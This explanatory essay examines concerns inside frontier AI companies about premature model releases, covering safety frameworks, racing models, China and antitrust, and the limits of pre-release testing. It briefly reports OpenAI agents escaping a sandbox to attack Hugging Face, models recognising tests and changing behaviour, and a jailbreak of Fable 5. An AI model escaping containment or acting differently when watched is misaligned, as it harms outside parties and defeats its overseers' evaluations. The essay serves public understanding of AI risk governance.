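# Worries inside AI companies about releasing models before their risks are understood

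## What is released, who decides, and what employees worry about

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For years some of their employees have warned, mostly in private and lately in public, that the companies release new models under pressure from rivals and before anyone knows what the models can do. The companies reply that they test their models first, publish much of what they find and sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI also argues that wide use of AI helps make it safer.

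The dispute reached a general audience in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His claim is an allegation, and OpenAI has its own account of the events. To judge either side, a reader needs to know what happens to a model between the start of training and its public release.

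### From training to release

A generative model is a program that produces text, code or images on request. It starts as a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. Engineers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do.

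Reinforcement learning follows. The model tries tasks, such as repairing software, a grader scores the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and search it for signs of trouble. Much of the training now concerns agents, which are models that carry out long sequences of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can therefore do damage while it is still in training if there is a gap in the restrictions meant to contain it.

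OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a different main defence in each. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, closed computing environments that are supposed to cut the model off from outside systems. During internal deployment, when only the company's own staff and systems can use the model, OpenAI tests alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and closely monitors the model's behaviour. The risk rises at this stage because employees may connect the model to the internet, the office chat program Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The same summary reports that OpenAI concedes its precautions slow down releases.

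Pre-release evaluation is a set of tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two layers. The first is automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. If the results call for it, slower studies follow, such as attacks on the model by human experts or trials in a biology laboratory. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may turn out to do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves.

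Release means making the model available to people outside the company, whether to selected customers or to everyone. In a staged release, the developer proceeds by model size or user group and checks the results after each step. A developer can also offer different versions to different groups. When Anthropic launched two models in June 2026, it gave general users Claude Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, and intended Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, for work in cybersecurity and biology, according to Neowin (2026). A developer can withdraw a model as long as it runs the model on computers it controls, but not after publishing the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

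### Who can stop a model

Each large developer has a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches High in biology, for example, when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

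At OpenAI, staff compile the test results in a report. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges which level the model has reached and whether the safeguards suffice, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the panel. The chief executive or the designee also appoints the panel's members, for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. OpenAI has said that company leaders brief this committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee's first chair after it became independent was Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the results and report a suspected breach, but they have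 no vote. An employee who thinks a launch is premature therefore has to persuade the chief executive or hope that the board steps in.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) updates Anthropic's framework, whose stated purpose is to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on whether a model had come near a dangerous threshold and whether to deploy it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in who sits on the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes). This power does not allow the Trust to stop a launch. In February 2026 Anthropic also widened the channel for employees to report breaches of the policy.

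The companies write these documents themselves and change them often. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was redrafting its framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. The older framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but to internal agents only if they are significant and mark a substantial advance in capability. It covers training even less for models below the Critical level. To fill part of that gap, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the full evidence-based arguments about risk used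 in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it has not achieved this yet.

The public sees a system card, the report on tests and risks that a company publishes with a model. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results for each risk area it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. A system card is a company's account of its own release decision, usually published after that decision is made.

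A government can also intervene after a model is released. On 12 June 2026, in the week Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers. According to Anthropic, as reported by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting round the limits on Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July.

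### Three worries that people run together

An insider is a current or former employee, executive or board member of a frontier developer, or a tester under contract to one. The group of contracted testers grew in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to give the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the material its own researchers use, including unfinished models (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, 2026). Insiders who say that models come out too early may mean any of three things.

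One worry is that competition sets the release date. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes Coxon accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing toward super-intelligent AI". His accusation is about building AI in general. Showing that rivalry set the date of a particular launch would take more evidence, such as a record that a company cut its tests short because a competitor was about to announce something. OpenAI's written rules do, however, allow it to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, conditions that OpenAI says are there to avoid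 a "race to the bottom on safety". Insiders who hold this worry tend to ask for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Another worry is that nobody understands the model when it ships. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its policy's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the sort of analysis that crossing the threshold would have called for. This does not show that the model was dangerous, but it does mean that the tests no longer gave a clear answer to this question. More time before launch would help only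 if someone had better tests to run.

The remaining worry is that companies promise in public what their staff doubt in private. After Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat of colleagues that this was what they had all been saying, and "It's just public-facing now", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times (2026). The article draws on a dozen employees at several companies, but this remark comes from one unnamed person, and "all" may have meant the people in that chat. The companies acknowledge the general danger publicly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that AI could do grievous harm to the world, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%. Any gap between public and private views concerns whether present precautions are good enough. An Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary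 that its models have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Both statements can be true, since the strongest safeguards in an industry may still be too weak. How much doubt stays private depends partly on whether employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company.

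Evidence for one of these worries is often poor evidence for another. A rival's upcoming launch could lead a company to ship a model that it understands quite well, including its known faults, and a company with no rivals could ship one that it does not understand. Staff may also think their managers are reckless without having heard them say anything false.

### The harms they have in mind

Insiders also differ in what they fear. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. Loss of control means the model takes harmful actions that nobody directed and that its developers cannot reliably prevent or stop. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for the two. To guard against malicious users, it can train the model to refuse, monitor requests and give access only to people it trusts. Those measures only partly protect against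 a misaligned model, so for that risk OpenAI relies instead on evidence that the model follows instructions, oversight of its actions, and limits on the systems it can reach.

Safety frameworks mostly leave out harm to a product's users, such as a chatbot deepening a teenager's distress. OpenAI's framework applies to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms elsewhere, and its *Safety* page (2026) lists new protections for teenagers in October 2026 as a separate item. A model can therefore pass every test in the framework and still hurt people in ways that employees predicted.

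Misuse by outsiders and harm to customers usually begin with release, unless someone steals the model first, but loss of control can begin in the laboratory. It did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes, during training and experiments, the protections it puts on released models. Developers have an ordinary reason to do this in some tests, because an evaluator cannot see how dangerous a model would be without its refusals if it still refuses. But safety then depends mostly on the sandbox and the people watching it.

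OpenAI's case for broad release also fits some harms better than others. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI with the car, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. They want many people to help build such defences for AI. The argument is strong for misuse and harm to users, because defenders need to work with a tool to prepare for it, and some faults show up only when the public uses it. It applies much less to an agent that breaks out during training, before the public has the model.

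The evidence on these questions includes economic models of competition, pre-release evaluations, company documents, letters and surveys of staff, testimony from named people, reports on particular launches, and decisions to hold a model back. Most of it relies at some point on the word of people with a stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in 2026, and, as Ghaffary notes, sceptics have long dismissed executives' dire predictions as a way to advertise their products' power or to invite rules that suit them. Employees have pay and careers to protect, those who resign have a decision to justify, and California has a case to win. Even outside testers work on terms the developer has agreed to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms for Apollo, which may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests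 to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI declines to attest. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a developer concedes that its own tests no longer settle the question.

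## Why a company that sees the danger may still release

A developer can admit that its tests no longer establish whether a model is safe and still launch it on schedule, perhaps out of recklessness or perhaps because it fears a rival will launch first. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express after Coxon's resignation, pointed out that every company can consider itself responsible even when the race as a whole is irresponsible. Researchers have built simple models of this situation that show when a careful company would be pushed to release early and when it could wait.

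### Two companies and one choice

Suppose two companies have each finished a model and must choose between "release now" and "test three more months". The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting money, reputation, the risk of harm and anything else its leaders care about.

| | Company B tests | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
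| **Company A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Company A doesn't know whether B will test or release, but with these numbers releasing is A's best choice either way. If B tests, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by testing. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by testing. The same is true for B, so both release and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies.

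The lone releaser's payoff might fall from 10 to 7 if a court could make the company pay for the harm it caused, or if customers might avoid a product whose maker skipped the tests. If B tests, A now does better by testing too, with 8 against 7. If B releases, A still does better by releasing, with 5 against 3. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both test and one in which both release, and which one occurs depends on whether the companies trust each other to test. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) to A on average, and releasing is worth 7p + 5(1 − p). Testing is better for A when p is above two-thirds. Under the original payoffs, testing was worth 2 points less than releasing at every value of p, so more trust would not have changed A's choice.

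Even in the original version, companies can have reason to keep testing if they face the same choice at every launch. Suppose each will stop testing for good once the other has jumped ahead. A company that jumps ahead then gains 2 points once and loses 3 points at every later launch, so it does better to keep testing if it gives each launch at least 40 per cent of the weight of the one before. A company that expects the next launch to settle the contest gives later ones almost no weight, so it faces the same dilemma as if there were only one launch.

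### What makes joint testing more likely

While working at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a table of this kind, with letters in place of numbers. They derived five factors that make a company more willing to keep up its safety work in the expectation that others will too. In the version of the example where the lone releaser gets 7, the factors look like this:

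| Factor | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will test | p rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both test | 8 becomes 9 |
| Low exposure | A company that tests alone loses less | 3 becomes 4 |
| Low advantage | A company that releases alone gains less | 7 becomes 6 |
| Shared downside | Both do worse if both release | 5 becomes 4 |

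Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the trust a company needs from two-thirds to one-half. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. Once A knows that B has more to gain from testing, A has more reason to expect B to test.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but competition doesn't usually drive them to cut back on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalise them for failures. They doubted that the same pressures would work as well on AI companies. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the developer may misjudge it as well. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's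 Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can punish offenders.

Askell and colleagues said their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think this often outweighs a head start. Where that is true, a company has little reason to skip tests. Askell and colleagues therefore analyzed pessimistic scenarios without predicting that AI would follow one.

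### Racing to the precipice

A company usually decides how much testing to do, rather than whether to test at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

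Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between teams, e. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it values it no more than a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose that all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them considers a tiny cut. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case out of n where the team would have won anyway. The temptation and the added danger balance when

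s = µ / (e × n)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. With three teams, full enmity and a µ of 1.5, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. More teams or more enmity make this worse. A higher µ makes it better, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners, and once µ reaches e × n the teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

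| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing how capable the teams are can make a race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak realises it can hardly win without taking risks, so it cuts its precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader is the one under pressure to cut them. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, and with full enmity it prefers a roughly one-in-five chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.3, where the runner-up could pass it only by abandoning safety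 altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent, even though the leader was ahead from the start.

The risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public. With two teams, an e of 0.5 and a µ of 1, it is 56 per cent in the first case and 42 per cent in the second. It is still lowest, at zero, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

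This need not contradict the view of Askell and colleagues that openness helps companies cooperate, because the two papers deal with different information. A company can judge how close the race is from news of a rival's capability, but it needs news of the rival's conduct, such as an outside inspector's report that the rival finished its tests, to know that it can test too without falling too far behind. A system card contains both kinds of information, so it is hard to predict whether publishing one will ease the race or speed it up.

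### When staying ahead looks like a duty

Both papers assume that the companies distrust one another. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) gave his account of where that distrust comes from at Anthropic. He joined the company in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November.

Zarkesh once believed, and still thinks others sincerely believe, that the world is better off if the people who build advanced AI understand its dangers and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who thinks Anthropic fits that description better than its rivals has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to defend, because falling behind would leave AI to less responsible developers. Zarkesh says the bar for any decision that risked Anthropic's position was disturbingly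 high. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and finally came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also lists changes to its safety policy among the results.

Zarkesh goes on to argue that if distrust of OpenAI justifies Anthropic's speed, Anthropic has a reason to keep distrusting OpenAI, because a kinder view would undermine its case for moving fast. He thinks individuals have a similar incentive. People who have built their lives around doing good find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, and he says he did not see how far this had distorted his own reasoning until he left.

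He is describing what Armstrong and colleagues would call a high e, held for moral reasons. This exposes a weak point in the 2019 paper, where Askell and colleagues treated companies as pure profit-seekers to get a worst case, reasoning that other motives would rarely push against responsible development. If Zarkesh is right, wanting to protect the world can make a company hurry just as wanting profit can, and a company full of conscientious people may be harder to slow down than a greedy one.

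His evidence is a former employee's reading of the company's history. He names no launch at which Anthropic cut tests short to stay ahead, and a company with an incentive to think badly of its rivals may still be right about them. He also credits Anthropic for its alignment research, for letting in outside evaluators and for delaying the training of its next model. This makes him more believable, but it also weakens his claim that the company finds it hard to let rivals get ahead.

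Anthropic answers that a careful company at the front can set standards for the others, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his account of how it works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. In the two-company example, a company that releases untested models would lose recruits, which lowers the 10. Amodei adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

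In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic much like that of its own staff, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would open itself to evaluators too, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. This is at least one case of a rival agreeing to follow Anthropic's example, but inspection is fairly easy to copy because it slows a company down very little. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also spurs others to race on capabilities, that its standards are still far too low, and that by Amodei's own admission a company can lead by example from second place. The last point is the most awkward for Anthropic, because if a company can set standards from second place, the need to set them can't justify a fight for first.

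Zarkesh doubts that the example reaches its audience. In EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he says it is difficult to lead people by example once you have alienated them. He now thinks his earlier view of Altman was "far too cynical". Amodei doesn't claim that example is enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wrote in an essay of 30 November that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

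### "China will not stop"

A foreign rival seems to make the dilemma worse, because American courts and laws can't change its incentives. The argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will keep their pace and take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He has written that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but also that building it too fast is reckless. He wants tighter export controls on chips so that American companies have room to be careful. InfoCom notes that Donald Trump, by contrast, has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

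ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to test the claim that China would carry on at the same speed. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, judged by release dates. The real gap is probably wider, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Part of China's progress comes from following American companies closely. Chinese developers can train on the answers of a stronger American model, which is called distillation, and they can buy specialised training data cheaply once it is no longer new. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead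 roughly in half.

Delaying releases would therefore slow China as well. If American companies held every new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from during that time, and ChinaTalk predicts that the gap would probably hold and might even widen. The China argument is therefore weakest as a reason not to test a finished model for three more months, the choice in the two-company example. It is stronger against limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research, which ChinaTalk predicts would erase a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

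These figures are rough. IFP had little to calibrate its estimate of distillation against, and other estimates differ considerably. Spies can also steal unreleased models. American companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, delaying a release would deprive Chinese developers of less, but the American lead ought to grow in any case.

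Concern about China is a reason to keep some American company ahead of the Chinese ones, but it doesn't justify Anthropic launching before OpenAI, or the reverse. A company can use China to defend its own place in the domestic race only if it also distrusts its American rivals, which brings the argument back to Zarkesh.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a Chinese lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He sees no demonstration that a slightly better model brings military domination, since factories, energy and alliances also matter. Believing in such a prize may itself do damage. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, reports that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a race between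 two players in which losing control can do more harm than winning does good. The more the players think the winner gains, the less room there is for any agreement. In the case where the leader would pause but the laggard would sprint to catch up, greater fear of a catastrophe ends the laggard's sprint, but cutting its chip supply doesn't. The columnist concludes that Amodei should have given more space to sharing accident reports with Beijing.

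Trust at that distance needs checking, and the column argues persuasively that this would be hard. Satellites could count the missiles that the arms treaties of the 1970s limited, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development.

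### The trouble with an agreement

The obvious solution for A and B in the two-company example is to sign a contract to test, but that may be illegal in the United States. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an agreement among AI companies to slow down could violate the Sherman Act's ban on pacts between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei therefore asked in his September essay for a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that outside evaluation was the only part of his plan that Anthropic undertook on its own. The slowdown depended on rivals and the government.

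Critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly safety rules would shut out new companies and entrench Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

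The theory gives good grounds for the suspicion. The payoffs in the example cover only the two companies, not the public. Two shops in a price war face the same payoffs. Both would be better off if they kept prices high, but each does best by undercutting the other. Customers gain when the shops fail to cooperate, and antitrust law exists to prevent such cooperation. So AI companies' shared preference for a joint delay doesn't show that the delay is good for anyone else. It benefits outsiders only if the extra months reduce harm to them by more than the lost competition hurts them. Askell and colleagues tried to reduce harm without losing competition by proposing that companies cooperate on a minimum of safety work and keep competing in research. An agreement on a shared list of tests fits that proposal much better than an agreement on launch dates.

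Antitrust law also explains less than the companies sometimes imply. It concerns agreements, so it doesn't stop a company from testing for three more months on its own, or block a statute that requires the same tests of everyone. By 30 November Amodei was asking Congress for such a statute, with government agencies or licensed outsiders running the tests. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", he wrote, in the translation in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the example, such a law would remove the option to release now. Smaller companies might still struggle to pay for the tests, so the complaint about incumbents would remain.

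### Where the models fit the real companies

The assumption of close competition fits best. Alberto judges that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. According to Axios, the more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed the petition Pacing the Frontier said no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Rivals also know much about each other's capabilities because companies advertise their test scores. Their situation is therefore closest to the case that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous at full enmity.

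Companies launch models repeatedly, and one that comes second in a round still has customers and another chance, so a race with a single finish line is a poor description of the industry. Repeated rounds should help cooperation, as the repeated version of the example shows. However, Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Executives who expect a small lead to keep growing may act as if there were a single finish line, whether or not one exists.

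Formal models of AI races do not distinguish between building a model and releasing it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team that builds the AI first wins. But a company can use a new model to speed up its own research without selling it to anybody. If the company tested the model for three more months before a public release, it would lose revenue and attention, but its research need not slow down. Competition could therefore lead a company to delay releases while rushing the work inside its own laboratory.

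A company also can't choose its exact level of safety. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 was uncertain, so the company was not trading a known amount of risk for a known amount of speed. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company may underinvest in safety unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences. Better payoffs would correct that kind of error only by giving the company more time to find it.

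The models also leave out outside intervention. Actions such as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic and California's suit against OpenAI lower what a company can expect to gain from an early release, though nobody has measured by how much. In the example, releasing is still the best choice whatever the rival does if the gain falls from 10 to 9, but not if it falls to 7.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He named no rival that had promised to do the same, and he said that no safety incident had forced the delay. Under the original payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, no company would do this. Anthropic's leaders may care enough about the danger that those payoffs never described them, or the delay may slow the company less than it seems,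 since UA.News reports that smaller research runs continued. The company had also listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days earlier and may expect to benefit from a reputation for caution. Each explanation would make a six-week delay easier for a company acting alone than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

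## What testing before release can and cannot show

If both companies in the two-company example tested for three more months, the benefit would depend on what they could learn about their models in that time. Insiders who say that nobody understands a model when it ships are complaining partly about shortened testing periods and partly about the tests themselves, which might be inadequate even at a company with no rivals and no deadline.

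### Forecasting the average but not the skill

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described the problem in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. The paper begins with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as a developer increases model size, training data and computing power in the right proportions. These regularities, called scaling laws, let a company forecast a model's loss before training it.

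Particular skills did not follow such a curve. In the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone extending the line from the small models would have predicted that the largest would fail at these additions. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day.

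A finished model can also have skills and biases that go unnoticed until someone tests for them. To illustrate this, the Anthropic team gave language models descriptions of real defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, though they didn't think anyone should use a language model for this. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92.

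Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to release such models anyway, because predictable average performance makes the investment less risky and a large model brings prestige. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author, so he had published a version of this worry four years before his own staff raised it publicly.

### Were the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

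The following year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates most of the suddenness. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets a point only if all five digits are right. If the model has probability p of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its probability of getting the point is p⁵.

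| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model steadily gets more digits right, but its score stays near zero and then jumps because only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also tested the models on more questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict scoring rules. The team also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by scoring them strictly.

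Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, overstated this work's findings by describing it under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the check on two exam benchmarks with smooth scoring rules and still found a tipping point when a model's loss fell below a certain level. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures, and inside models during a single training run.

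Schaeffer went on to study why forecasts still fail. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers first measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer among everything it might write. On one science benchmark, this probability tracked computing power closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to 40%. This is because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but raises that of a wrong one from 5% to 25%, the model now fails the question despite having learned something.

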